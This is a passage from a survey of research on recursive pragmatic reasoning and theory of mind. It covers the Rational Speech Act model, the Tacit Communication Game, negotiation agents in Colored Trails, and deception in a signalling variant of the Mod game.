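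The model can be written as a table with examples in the rows and concepts in the columns, and a positive number wherever an example fits a concept. If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, the learner's inference amounts to rescaling each row to sum to one. If the teacher has no prior preference among examples, her choice amounts to rescaling each column in the same way. Repeating the two steps in turn is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, a matrix scaling method that mathematicians have studied since the 1960s.

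One example can be read as a choice between the words "some" and "all". "Some" is true whether a person ate some or all of the biscuits, while "all" is true only if she ate them all. A listener who hears "some" gives "not all" a probability of 0.5 after the first round of rescaling, 0.75 after the second and 0.83 after the third. After *k* rounds, the probability is 1 − 1/(2*k*), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

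Yang and colleagues prove that for a square table the process converges whenever each concept can be paired with a fitting example of its own. Communication in the limit is perfect if and only if there is exactly one such pairing of all the concepts with examples.

The limit can depend on words that seem irrelevant. Without "green", the blue-square example has only one such matching, which pairs "circle" with the blue circle, "square" with the green square and "blue" with the blue square. Belief in the blue square after "blue" still starts at 0.6, but it then rises to 0.69 and 0.75 and tends to 1 instead of 2/3. This happens because the speaker now has to use "square" for the green square, which makes "square" a worse word for the blue square and "blue" a better one.

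In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the result to unequal priors by linking it to optimal transport. That field began with the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Here, the teacher moves probability from concepts to examples. A move counts as low effort if the example is easy to produce and would lead the learner to the right concept. Repeated rescaling finds the plan that takes the least effort, with some randomness allowed.

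In this framework, RSA is an approximation that stops after one or two steps. Taking more steps helps when the two sides' assumptions differ slightly. In simulations where the researchers altered 3 per cent of one party's table, one-step communication deteriorated more than communication at the limit of the recursion. Making the agents choose more decisively magnified small disagreements.

The limit also matched people better in one case, the interpretation of "two of the apples are red". If "two" literally means "at least two", a single step of recursion leaves the listener unsure, but the limit gives "exactly two", which is how people understand it. Someone who already takes the literal meaning to be "exactly two" needs no recursion.

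Convergence does not guarantee that each extra step improves communication. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, showed that the steps of RSA never lower the following quantity:

G = H(words | objects) + α × (expected utility)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the speaker's words are to someone who knows the object. Utility is the quantity the speaker weighs in the formula for S1. G cannot rise for ever, so it settles. But the speaker can raise G by becoming either more informative or more random, and when α is below 1, the gain from randomness can outweigh the gain from informativeness. In their basic case, where every word fits every object at least slightly, α = 1 separates an uninformative limit from perfect communication.

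The existence of a limit partly answers the worry about infinite regress, since endless layers of reasoning can converge on one definite interpretation that people can reach without thinking through them all. It also makes it harder to test whether people reason at a fixed order. After ten rounds, the listener who hears "some" gives "not all" a probability of 0.950, and after eleven 0.955, a difference that few experiments could detect. How close people come to the limit also varies between tasks. They seem to reach it for numerals, but they averaged 57 per cent in Franke and Degen's complex trials, where the limit is certainty at α = 1 with equal priors.

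### Can depth be told apart from decisiveness?

A listener who expects speakers to be very decisive can draw the same conclusions as a listener who reasons through more layers. In the original blue-square example, one cycle with α = 1.32 gives the same probabilities as two cycles with α = 1, for every word and every object. One cycle with α = 1.58 gives the probabilities that repeated cycles with α = 1 converge to. A researcher who had only this set of objects could not tell the two explanations apart, just as the restaurant routes could not distinguish an actor's order from her dislike of walking.

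Zaslavsky and colleagues reject the common view that α and depth simply trade off, because α also determines what the recursion moves toward. Still, their own results show that data can constrain depth only loosely, since two models that fitted almost equally well gave very different depths. On data from an earlier experiment whose objects had the structure of the blue-square problem, RSA fitted listeners' choices best with one cycle and α = 0.9, at a correlation of 0.98. A variant in which speakers also favour words they use often overall fitted best with five cycles and α = 1.2, at a correlation of 0.97.

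Varying the objects partly solves the problem. An exhaustive listener guesses on complex trials whatever the value of α, because he thinks the speaker was equally likely to use the message for either monster. A change in decisiveness therefore cannot reproduce his combination of success on simple trials and failure on complex ones. The objection does not undermine Franke and Degen's conclusion that listeners differ in type, though it would undermine a claim that someone reasons through exactly four or five layers.

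### Speakers who care what the listener does

The speaker in RSA tries to give the listener accurate beliefs, but people often speak to get something done. If a friend is about to step into a busy road, telling him about a passing cloud may be informative, but it won't help him. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compares three speakers. One tries to make the listener's beliefs accurate, another tries to get him to take a particular action, and the third gives him beliefs that should lead to good choices. In the road example, the second might say "Cross after that car passes!" and the third "Look both ways!"

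An ordinary reference game cannot distinguish the three speaker models, because only one object is right and a listener who knows which one the speaker means also knows what to do. In a simulation of such a game, all three models behaved identically, so RSA's good fit to human speakers is no evidence that people choose words to influence listeners' beliefs.

Sumers and colleagues then simulated a game in which each colour and shape had a value, and the listener had to choose the most valuable of three objects after hearing the value of one feature. The belief-oriented speaker always told the truth, and the listener chose the best object half the time. The action-oriented speaker told the truth 33 per cent of the time. She might say that circles were worth 2 when they were worth 1, if this would make the listener choose correctly. With her, he chose the best object 77 per cent of the time,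 but her messages were slightly less useful to him for other sets of objects.

These simulations do not show what people do, though Sumers and colleagues cite an experiment by Qing and Franke (2015) that favoured action-oriented speakers. The objection concerns the speaker's purpose and does not affect her depth of reasoning. All three speakers still have to predict what the listener will believe, because his beliefs determine his choice.

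### Right answers without the reasoning

The model could also predict people's choices correctly but be wrong about how they make them. In *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, White, Mu and Goodman explore the idea that speakers learn to produce the results of pragmatic reasoning without working through it each time. A speaker who has often seen "circle" succeed where "blue" failed might simply say "circle".

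Franke and Degen present their types as an account of what people compute, not how they compute it, which is the same reply Geurts and Rubio-Fernandez gave in defense of Grice. Researchers need more than a record of people's choices to find out how they compute it.

*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* used participants' explanations to classify their strategies. Some participants interpreted the message backwards, so on hearing "red" they picked the only object that wasn't red. Someone doing this never chooses the target and looks incompetent in the data, even though they are reasoning consistently about a different problem.

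In a doctoral dissertation, Mayn found that logical reasoning and theory of mind predicted people's performance in a reference game, but working memory did not. The link with theory of mind suggests that people who do well think about the speaker. If they were holding several nested layers of reasoning in mind, working memory would probably help too, so the result fits a short chain of reasoning better than a long one.

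### Language models with the recursion built in

Recent work on language models has mostly used RSA to design better speakers. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. The earlier one, from 2023, advises people on what to say in a difficult situation. It writes several candidate messages, simulates how different audiences would react and recommends the best. Human judges preferred its advice to that of simpler versions. Liu and colleagues classify the whole procedure as one step of recursive inference.

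The other, by Qiu and colleagues (2025), plays Wavelength, a party game in which a player gives a clue to help others locate a hidden point on a scale, such as cold to hot. A language model proposes clues, separate calls to the model estimate how well each clue would point to the right place, and the system picks one by Bayesian calculation. This improved the play of a wide range of models, even when they already reasoned step by step.

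The improvement suggests that the models did not fully use this inference when they chose clues on their own, although they could supply the estimates it needed. Gelpí and colleagues also found it useful to combine a language model's estimates with recursion supplied by the designers, in their case to infer a diner's tastes. Because the designers supplied the recursion, we cannot tell from either system what order of reasoning a language model uses unaided.

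*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) models the listener's side by simulating readers who judge political claims. At depth 0, a reader takes a claim at face value. At depth 1, the reader asks why someone would make it, and at depth 2, the reader considers what the speaker wants them to think everyone believes. One version uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to supply background judgments, such as how reliable a type of source usually is.

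Madhyastha reports that readers who were partly aware of speakers' motives seemed to end up worse off than readers who were unaware of them. The system's success in separating true claims from false ones came mostly from how much the simulated readers retained about the credibility of sources, not from how deeply they reasoned. RSA assumes that the speaker is trying to help. A reader who looks for the intention behind a claim and wrongly assumes it is helpful may be easier to mislead than a reader who never looks for it.

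## Two players who must invent a signal: the Tacit Communication Game

The two players in the Tacit Communication Game have to invent their signals, whereas speakers and listeners in a reference game start with a shared vocabulary. Each player has a token that starts in the centre of a three-by-three board and has to end up on its own target tile. Only the sender knows the targets. He moves first, and his path is his only message, so on the way to his own target he has to show the receiver where hers is. Then she moves. Both players learn whether they succeeded, but after a failure the receiver is not told where she should have gone.

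In the full game, tokens have shapes and may also have to face a particular way. De Weerd and colleagues describe experiments by Jan Peter de Ruiter's group in which pairs of people succeeded in over 95 per cent of the "conventional" trials, where both tokens have the same shape. The sender usually goes to the receiver's target, pauses there and then continues to his own. People find it harder when the sender has a circle and the receiver a triangle, because the sender can't show a direction by turning a circle. Many senders then move back and forth between two tiles to indicate which way the triangle should point. Pairs still do better than chance, but receivers do not always understand.

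Any code will work if both players stick to it, and a pair that has found one can keep using it without thinking about each other's minds. De Weerd and colleagues therefore asked whether theory of mind helps people find a code. They wanted to test the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that cooperation was crucial to the development of human abilities such as theory of mind. Many animals cooperate without higher-order theory of mind, so supporting the hypothesis requires finding a kind of cooperation in which higher-order theory of mind helps.

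### One message at three orders

The simulated agents play only with circles, so only position matters. Tiles 1 to 9 run from left to right along each row, starting at the top left. The sender's target is tile 1 and the receiver's is tile 3. The sender sends "rull" (right, up, left, left), a path from the centre through tiles 6, 3 and 2 to tile 1. The receiver guesses tile 6, and the trial fails.

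A zero-order sender treats the receiver like a coffee machine with unlabelled buttons. He learns which response each signal produces and expects the same response next time, whether or not it was the one he wanted. Suppose he sends "rull" and the receiver wrongly goes to tile 6. He concludes that "rull" sends her to tile 6. A zero-order receiver learns only which responses succeed, so she concludes that "rull" means any tile except 6. He then uses "rull" only when he wants her on tile 6, the one tile she has ruled out.

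A first-order receiver puts herself in the sender's place. She realises that he now expects "rull" to send her to tile 6, so she goes there the next time she sees it. The failed message now has a meaning they can both use, even though she never learned what he originally meant by it. She can also narrow down what an unfamiliar message means. If "ul" has already worked for one arrangement of targets, a new message probably refers to a different arrangement, since the sender would otherwise have reused "ul".

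A first-order sender puts himself in the receiver's place instead. He knows she wants to reach her target, and he expects her to avoid tile 6 after the failure. If he trusts this prediction enough, he keeps sending "rull" for tile 3 until she tries it.

De Weerd and colleagues ran the simulations with two kinds of sender. One simply prefers short messages. The other, which is closer to how people play, prefers short messages that pass through the receiver's target. Second-order reasoning helps the second kind of sender to choose a path. Before sending "rull", he considers what a first-order receiver would make of it:

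- Tile 2 is on the path, but for that target he could have sent "ul", which is shorter.
- Tile 3 is possible, because no route through tile 3 to tile 1 takes fewer than four moves.
- Tile 6 is possible for the same reason.

She would therefore have to guess between tiles 3 and 6. The message "urll" (up, right, left, left) is just as long but passes only through tiles 2, 3 and 1. If the receiver rules out tile 2 as before, only tile 3 remains, so the sender chooses "urll".

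The receiver excludes tile 2 by considering what the sender could have sent instead, as listeners do when they assume that someone who says "finger" doesn't mean the thumb. But the agents use less information than a Rational Speech Act listener would. They give tiles 3 and 6 equal probability after "rull", although the sender has two equally short routes to choose from for tile 3 and three for tile 6. A sender who picks among the shortest routes at random sends "rull" half the time for tile 3 and a third of the time for tile 6. Bayes' rule then gives tile 3 a probability of 0.6, as in the blue square example.

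### How the agents change order

Since these agents can also reason below their highest order, they have to decide how far to trust each order. For a first-order agent, the combined prediction is

B₁ = c₁ × b₁ + (1 − c₁) × b₀

Here b₀ and b₁ are the probabilities that zero- and first-order reasoning assign to each tile, and c₁ is the agent's confidence in first-order reasoning, from 0 to 1. A second-order agent combines its second-order prediction with B₁ in the same way, using a separate confidence c₂.

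After "rull" has failed, a sender's zero-order reasoning gives tile 6 a probability of 1, and his first-order reasoning gives each of the other eight tiles 1/8. If his confidence in first-order reasoning is 0.5, he expects tile 6 with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/16. A message he has never sent gives every tile 1/9, which is more than 1/16, so he will use a new message for tile 3. He will send "rull" again for that tile only if his confidence is above 8/9.

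He updates this confidence by checking his predictions, and bolder predictions have larger effects. If first-order reasoning allows *n* tiles, the update has strength

f = (10 − n) / 9

A correct prediction changes his confidence, c, to (1 − f) × c + f, and a wrong one changes it to (1 − f) × c. When he predicts a single tile, f is 1, so his confidence goes to 1 or 0. When he predicts "anywhere but tile 6", f is 2/9. Starting from 0.5, his confidence then falls to 0.39 if the receiver goes to tile 6 again and rises to 0.61 if she goes somewhere else.

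The receiver gets less feedback. After a success, her confidence in an order goes to 1 if that order predicted the right tile and to 0 if it did not. After a failure, she still doesn't know which tile was right, so she loses confidence only in an order that had pointed to a single tile.

### Which pairs succeed

Each pair played until it had succeeded at least once with all 56 arrangements of targets. The table shows the average number of failed trials before this happened.

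| Sender's order | Receiver's order | Sender prefers short messages | Sender prefers short messages through the receiver's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 771 | 776 |
| Zero | First | 49 | 6.8 |
| Zero | Second | 290 | 109 |
| First | Zero | 221 | 225 |
| First | First | 139 | 85 |
| First | Second | 108 | 12.9 |
| Second | Zero | 258 | 249 |
| Second | First | 52 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 144 | 0 |

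Two zero-order agents can establish communication, but they fail more than 13 times per arrangement. A receiver who tried the nine tiles in turn would average only four failures, which is about what a first-order sender achieves with a zero-order receiver. The sender knows that the receiver is eliminating tiles but cannot speed this up. First-order reasoning is much more useful to the receiver, because it lets her turn a failed message into a working one.

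Two first-order agents do worse than a zero-order sender with a first-order receiver because each assumes the other uses zero-order reasoning. After "rull" fails, the receiver expects the sender to use it for tile 6 and is ready to go there, but the sender expects the receiver to avoid tile 6 and saves "rull" for another tile. The University of Groningen's *Tacit Communication Game*, an online version in which visitors can play with the agents, describes both as mistaken and recommends that one of them use zero-order reasoning. The agents eventually succeed because their confidence changes as they play.

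In general, the best response to a partner who reasons at order *k* is to reason at order *k* + 1. Higher orders do not help by themselves. When a sender who prefers short messages stays at zero order, raising the receiver from first to second order increases the failures from 49 to 290. The receiver can go back to first-order reasoning, but she often learns little from a failed trial about which order to trust.

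The last two columns show why the benefit of second-order reasoning depends on a shared bias. A sender who only wants to be brief might use "ul" for one target and "lu" for another, and neither path indicates which target it stands for. A receiver who puts herself in his place therefore learns little from a message she hasn't seen before. Second-order reasoning doesn't help the sender either. He thinks that she thinks that he expects her on tile 6 after the failure, so he predicts that she will go there, as a zero-order sender would. This is probably why the two kinds of sender do almost equally well with a first-order receiver, with 49 failures and 52.

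If the sender prefers to pass through the receiver's target, his path depends on something only he knows, which she can infer from the path. With a zero-order sender and a first-order receiver, this preference reduces failures from 49 to 6.8. A second-order sender can also foresee which paths would leave the receiver unsure and avoid them, so she understands every message the first time she sees it. A second-order receiver does equally well, and she can always use first-order reasoning, which is all these messages require. The preference makes no difference to a zero-order receiver, who does not consider why the sender chose his path.

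In these results, higher-order theory of mind helps a pair to cooperate, as the Vygotskian hypothesis predicts, but only if the two already share an idea of what a natural message looks like. The same group's negotiation agents benefit from second-order reasoning without such a shared bias. The condition is also stronger than it may appear, because the agents in this game understand others by simulating themselves. A receiver who would send messages through her partner's target assumes that he does too, and in the simulations she is always right. People who begin from different assumptions, like those who disagreed about whether a fast movement meant a near or a far target, would not have this advantage.

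The agents also don't pause at the receiver's target, which is the most noticeable feature of human play. A sender whose own target is tile 3 might tell the receiver to go to tile 1 by sending "ul.rr", where the dot is a pause. The agent sends "ulrr", because it treats the pause as a wasted action. De Weerd and colleagues infer from people's high success rate that they take their partner's perspective from the start. The simulation supports this inference if players' only alternative is to learn by trial and error. But a receiver who simply went wherever the sender paused would also do well, without any theory of mind.

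### Rules of thumb or perspective-taking

Recipient design is the tailoring of a message to its audience. Someone giving directions to a tourist may use simple words because she has thought about what he would probably understand, or because a foreign accent automatically makes her speak that way. Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012) point out in *Recipient design in human communication* that earlier findings from the game fit either explanation. In one study, adults paused longer on the target when they believed they were playing with a child. The same confederate played in both conditions, and the difference gradually disappeared. Senders might have thought about what a child would notice, or they might have been more obvious with children out of habit and eased off when it proved unnecessary.

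To separate the explanations, Blokpoel and colleagues examined what senders did after different kinds of mistake. They analysed data from 46 people who had played 80 trials in pairs during a brain-imaging experiment, taking turns as sender. Most trials involved tokens of different shapes, and pairs got 72 per cent right on average. They measured the sender's longest pause on the receiver's target relative to the time he spent on other tiles, and compared the result with that from his previous turn as sender.

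When the receiver had chosen the wrong tile but the right orientation, the next relative pause was about 12 per cent longer on average. The pause did not change reliably after a mistake in orientation alone, or significantly when both location and orientation were wrong. A simple rule of pausing longer whenever the location was wrong could explain the first two results, but it predicts a longer pause in the third case too.

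After these combined mistakes, however, senders spent about 9 per cent less time on the neighbouring tile when they wiggled. Suppose the target is the bottom right tile and the triangle should point up. The sender wiggles between that tile and the one above it. A receiver who takes the upper tile for the target will put her token there and point it down, so a single misunderstanding produces both mistakes. Leaving the upper tile sooner makes it clearer which of the two is the target. Blokpoel and colleagues conclude that senders worked out why the receiver had gone wrong. One could instead write a special rule for each combination of mistakes, but the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of cues.

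The statistics are too weak to establish this argument. The pause also grew after combined mistakes, by about 7 per cent, and the researchers tested each change against zero without testing whether 12 per cent differed from 7. Senders may therefore have followed the simple rule in both cases. Only two of the six tests gave p-values below 0.05 (0.04 and 0.03), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. The faster wiggle after combined mistakes is better evidence for perspective-taking, since an obvious rule for correcting orientation would be to wiggle more slowly, but it is based on only 25 trials.

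*Sources of variability in human communicative skills* studies the question through differences between people. Pairs first practised one set of problems until they had a working rule, then met new problems mixed in with the old ones. Their success in creating new signals depended on a combination of how well the sender understood intentions and how well the receiver recognised patterns, though no single test score accounted for it. This is nearly the reverse of the simulations, where theory of mind helped the receiver most. Human receivers may be able to rely on pattern recognition if senders take their perspective and produce clear signals.

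### Signalling by surprise

A more recent proposal is that senders attract attention by moving unexpectedly. Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, with 60 pairs playing on a four-by-four board. They changed the game so that the receiver could see the sender's target, and replayed every path at a constant speed so that pauses could not serve as signals. Pairs lost a point for each move.

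Senders used three kinds of path. In the two groups of participants, they made a side trip into the receiver's target and out again in 64 and 55 per cent of trials, and receivers understood this 87 and 88 per cent of the time. They zigzagged between the target and a neighbouring tile in 21 and 27 per cent of trials, and receivers understood this 63 and 76 per cent of the time. In the remaining trials they only passed through the target, and receivers found it 42 and 29 per cent of the time.

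The researchers' Surprise model starts from the expectation that a moving object will keep going in the same direction. With the values that best fitted the first group, the probability of going straight on is 0.61, that of each turn 0.14 and that of turning back 0.10. The surprise of a move is

surprise = −log₂ P(move)

which gives 0.7 for going straight on, 2.8 for a turn and 3.3 for turning back. The full model also expects the sender to move towards his own target. Until he reaches the receiver's target, he favours surprising moves but takes account of the cost of extra steps. After that, he goes to his own target by the shortest route.

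This model fitted about four fifths of senders better than two reduced versions, one with only the expectations about direction and one with only those about the sender's target. The comparison shows that both parts are useful, but not that people communicate without theory of mind, because it included no theory-of-mind model. The researchers simulated one such model separately and found that its messages did not resemble people's, which counts against that model of perspective-taking but does not rule out others.

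Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025), in *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, made a more direct comparison. Forty people acted as receivers for four simulated senders, with 30 trials for each. Three of the senders used theory of mind, though with different rules from those of de Weerd's agents:

- The zero-order sender takes the shortest path through the receiver's target to his own.
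- The first-order sender expects the receiver to guess among the tiles on the path, so he visits as few different tiles as possible. Reducing the candidates from five to four raises her chance from 0.20 to 0.25.
- The second-order sender expects her to rule out tiles that a shorter path would have covered, so he makes a detour that only her target can explain.

Receivers found the target 67 per cent of the time with the surprise sender and 78 per cent with the second-order sender, and did significantly worse with the other two. Buidze and colleagues conclude that surprise works about as well as second-order reasoning, but a difference of 11 percentage points is not obviously small. They report only that its *p*-value was above 0.001, so it could still be below the usual threshold of 0.05. Their Bayesian test slightly favoured a difference in accuracy, by a factor of about 1.6, which is too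 little to settle the question. Receivers also responded faster to the second-order sender, in 1.8 seconds compared with 2.3.

They also argue that the surprise sender's messages were more like people's. It zigzagged in 66 per cent of trials and made side trips in 33 per cent, while the second-order sender made side trips in 83 per cent. People in the earlier experiment made side trips more often than they zigzagged, so the comparison does not obviously favour the surprise sender. But the percentages depend on how often the receiver's target lay on the sender's direct route, because people zigzag more when it does.

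The model also overlaps with theory of mind. As Buidze and colleagues acknowledge, a sender who wants to surprise the receiver has to assume something about what she expects. If he works out her expectations and chooses a move to violate them, he is reasoning about her mind. The model is simpler because it uses one fixed set of expectations for everybody. It can explain why side trips stand out, even to a stranger on the first trial, but not why a sender would change his signal after a particular misunderstanding, because nothing in the model changes when the receiver makes a mistake. De Weerd's agents do learn from mistakes, but they have no reason to make a movement conspicuous.

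### Brain imaging

*Brain mechanisms underlying human communication* (Noordzij and colleagues, 2009) reports two functional MRI studies in which senders planning new signals and receivers interpreting them used overlapping parts of the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. We would expect this overlap if senders predict how a signal will look by running their own process for recognising intentions, much as de Weerd's agents simulate their partners. Blokpoel and colleagues note that the region might instead hold representations shared by sender and receiver, which would become active in both without either taking the other's perspective.

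Buidze and colleagues measured how receivers responded to each step of a message. More surprising steps produced wider pupils and stronger signals at electrodes over the front and centre of the head. The researchers traced these signals to brain areas involved in planning movements and detecting errors. Receivers therefore notice unexpected moves, but they would also have to notice them to ask why the sender made them, so these responses are compatible with either account.

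In *Neural mechanisms of communicative innovation*, Stolk, Verhagen and colleagues (2013) tracked brain activity over longer periods using magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that this activity produces. They concluded that creating and understanding new signals rely on the same computations, and that these follow a different timescale from the individual movements. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a receiver only reacts to each surprising step. In *Conceptual Alignment*, Stolk, Verhagen and Toni interpret such findings as evidence that partners jointly build a temporary set of shared concepts and use signals to test whether they agree, a process that goes beyond one person modelling another.

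Stolk, Noordzij and colleagues, in *Cerebral coherence between communicators marks the emergence of meaning*, found that brain activity was synchronised only between partners who had a history of communicating with each other. The synchronisation came from episodes in which partners had to adjust their understanding of how they were using a signal, and was absent when they used stereotyped signals. This fits de Weerd and colleagues' view that players need to think about each other while establishing a code and can stop once they have one.

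## Negotiation and deception, where interests conflict

Both players in the Tacit Communication Game want the receiver to find her target, so neither gains from a misunderstanding, but negotiators sometimes do. A buyer who reveals that she needs a large garden helps the seller suggest terms that suit her, but he may also raise the price, so she has to decide how much to let him infer.

*Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) used simulated agents to test the idea that higher-order theory of mind evolved for mixed-motive situations such as negotiation, where people gain by cooperating but compete over how to share the gains. The agents played Colored Trails, a board game designed for research on how people and computers make decisions together.

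### Making and interpreting offers

Two players start in the centre of a five-by-five board with tiles of five colours. Each has four coloured chips and a goal at least three steps away, which the other player doesn't know. To move onto a tile, a player must hand in a chip of the same colour. Players earn 100 points for each step towards their goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for each chip left over. Before they move, they take turns proposing how to redistribute the chips. A player can accept an offer, make a counter-offer or end the negotiation, which leaves both with their original chips. Both players lose one point each round.

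Suppose Ana can get within one step of her goal with two grey chips to spare, for a score of 300. She needs a white chip, and Ben has three. Swapping both grey chips for a white one would raise her score to 800. But Ben offers her his only grey chip for her black one.

At zero order, Ana learns what Ben accepts without considering what he wants. His offer would leave him with three white chips and a black one, so she now thinks he is less likely to accept fewer of either colour. If her learning speed is 0.5, she halves her estimate of a trade's chance of success for each colour in which it would leave him with fewer chips than his offer. The trade she had in mind would leave him with two white chips and no black one, which is fewer of both colours, so it now seems a quarter as likely to succeed.

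At first order, Ana asks why Ben wants the black chip. His goal could be in any of twelve places, and she rules out those where the trade would not raise his score. If his goal were the bottom right corner, he would gain 600 points. The bottom left is unlikely, because he would gain only 50 points and could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead of the grey one. Once Ana has an idea of Ben's goal, she can look for a trade that helps them both.

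At second order, she also considers what her reply will tell Ben about her own goal. De Weerd and colleagues compare two offers she could make, one that would let him rule out five of the twelve places and one that would let him rule out only two. The more informative offer makes it easier for him to propose something that suits her. She can also suggest a false goal by exaggerating the value of the chips she already has. She has no preference for honesty and does whatever she expects will score highest. The second-order actors in the models of showing wanted the observer to believe the truth, whereas Ana cares about Ben's beliefs only because they affect what he will offer or accept.

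### What each order gained

In the simulations, after 200 practice games, pairs of agents played 1,000 games, each on a new board. Learning speed mattered greatly. An agent with a learning speed of zero never revises its beliefs, so it repeats the same offer until its partner gives in.

Two zero-order agents did very well when both had a learning speed of about 0.2, together gaining more than 400 points in an average of 4.4 turns. But each could get a larger share by learning more slowly, and if neither would concede, the negotiation failed. De Weerd and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

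A first-order agent prevented this breakdown by looking for something its stubborn partner would accept. The partner then got most of the benefit. First-order reasoning therefore made agreement more reliable but gave the reasoner no advantage over a zero-order partner.

Second-order agents usually did better than first-order partners, whatever their learning speeds. Two second-order agents shared the gains about equally, and the learning speed that was best for each was also best for the pair, so neither had an incentive to hold out at the other's expense. Their highest combined score was still lower than that of the best zero-order pairs. Against a zero-order partner, second-order reasoning was no better than first-order, because a zero-order partner doesn't infer anyone's goal.

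De Weerd and colleagues attribute the success of second-order agents to their ability to communicate their interests. The scores fit this explanation, but they do not show how much of the advantage came from revealing goals and how much from disguising them. Higher-order agents also look further ahead, which alone might produce some of the same gains. A zero-order agent considers only whether its partner will accept an offer, while a first-order agent also predicts the counter-offer. Second-order agents often began with offers they expected their partners to reject, to get a better offer in return.

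The researchers then had 27 students play eight games against each of three agents: zero-order, first-order and second-order. The students knew they would face different agents but not that the agents reasoned differently. On average, they scored 60 points more than the zero-order agent and 50 fewer than the first-order agent. Their scores did not differ significantly from the second-order agent's.

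De Weerd and colleagues used a third-order agent to estimate which order of reasoning the students' offers resembled. The offers looked more like second-order reasoning when the partner was a second-order agent, and the researchers conclude that such a partner encourages people to reason at that order. But the students always played a given set of eight boards with the same partner. They may have made different offers because the boards differed, or because they were responding to the second-order agent's offers, without reasoning more deeply about its mind.

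### Familiar and unfamiliar boards

First-order reasoning brought larger gains in a later version with three players. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), two rivals each made one offer to a responder, who accepted whichever was better for her or neither. All three players could see one another's goals, so offers no longer revealed anything about them. Theory of mind instead helped the rivals outbid each other.

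Suppose a zero-order rival is equally likely to make an offer that would leave the responder with fewer points and one that would give her 55. A first-order player could also offer her 55 and keep 75 for himself, but he would lose the trade a quarter of the time and so gain 56.25 points on average. If he offers her 60, he keeps 70 and always gets the trade. A second-order player expects his rival to work this out. In the researchers' example, his best response is to offer 60 as well, which gives him an even chance of gaining 65.

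The benefit of first-order reasoning depended on what the agents could learn from experience. The table shows a player's average gain against a zero-order rival in a game where reaching the goal was worth 50 points.

| Previous 1,000 games | Zero-order player | First-order player |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, chips and goals | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| New board, chips and goals each time | 0 | 22.0 |

The zero-order player kept a separate record for each board and assumed that any offer not yet seen there would succeed. On new boards, the player therefore asked for all the responder's chips and gained nothing. The zero-order agents in the alternating-offers study were more capable because they classified trades by how many chips each side gave up, which let them apply what they learned on one board to another. Rules simpler than theory of mind can therefore also help with unfamiliar boards, and much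 of the 22-point advantage comes from comparing first-order reasoning with an agent that cannot generalise.

Better reasoning by the rivals mostly benefited the responder. On the familiar board, when both rivals went from zero-order to second-order reasoning, the responder's average gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 points, while each rival's fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4. The rivals made more generous offers because each expected the other to do so.

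### The Mod game

The Mod game, which Frey and Goldstone introduced in 2013, is a larger version of rock-paper-scissors. Players simultaneously choose a number from 1 to 24 and score a point for each opponent whose number is exactly one lower. The numbers form a circle, so 1 beats 24. If everyone chose at random, nobody could gain by changing strategy. But people tend to repeat their last number or go up by as many as four.

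Suppose everyone chose 4 in the last round. A zero-order player expects them to choose 4 again and chooses 5. A first-order player expects the others to choose 5 and chooses 6, and a second-order player chooses 7. These orders of reasoning are easier to tell apart with 24 numbers than in rock-paper-scissors, where a third-order player would make the same move as a zero-order player.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, compared people's choices with those of groups of five simulated agents. Zero-order agents almost always went up by one. First-order agents kept changing the size of their steps, while people, like second- and third-order agents, most often went up by the same amount as before. The researchers conclude that people's play was closest to second-order reasoning or above. But a player who added two to her last number each time would show the same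 regularity without thinking about anyone else.

In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge included rules of this kind among the possible explanations for how 16 students played. They explained theory of mind to the students and told them each opponent's order of theory of mind, except for one agent that switched order at random.

| Opponent | Students' median wins in 20 rounds | Average response time |
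|---|---|---|
| First-order | 16 | 3.7 seconds |
| Second-order | 5 | 5.7 seconds |
| Third-order | 3 | 6.7 seconds |
| Random order | 1 | 4.8 seconds |

Someone guessing would win about 0.8 rounds. Veltman and colleagues estimate that students used up to fourth-order reasoning against the second- and third-order agents. The slower responses are consistent with this, but the students won no more than about a quarter of the rounds. Their success against the first-order agent is weaker evidence of theory of mind, because this agent goes up by two each time as long as a student keeps winning, and the student can keep winning by doing the same.

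### Signals that may be lies

*Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game* (Top, de Weerd and colleagues, 2025) adds a signal to the Mod game. Before each round, one of the two players announces a number but does not have to play it. If he announces 7 and plays it, the other player can choose 8 and score. The players take turns signalling, so if both were honest, one of them could score every round and they would share the points.

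A signaller who expects the receiver to trust him can instead announce 7 and play 9, which beats the 8 she plays because she believes him. A receiver who expects this lie can play 10. In the paper's terms, the trusting receiver uses zero-order theory of mind, the liar first-order and the suspicious receiver second-order.

Twenty-one students played this game with one another and with a computer agent that they could not tell from a person. Signallers kept their word in fewer than a third of rounds, and receivers chose the number above the signal about as often. Students scored 15 per cent of the points that perfect cooperation would have brought, compared with 13 per cent in the original game and about 4 per cent for random play. When two students played each other, one of them always stopped cooperating within the first three rounds.

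This does not show that people prefer lying when honesty pays, because most of the students may have been trying to beat the other player, even though they were instructed to score as many points as they could. Everyone received 10 euros regardless of score, and both scores were on the screen. In questionnaires, 18 of the 21 students used words such as "win" or "opponent", and only three recognised that both players could gain by cooperating.

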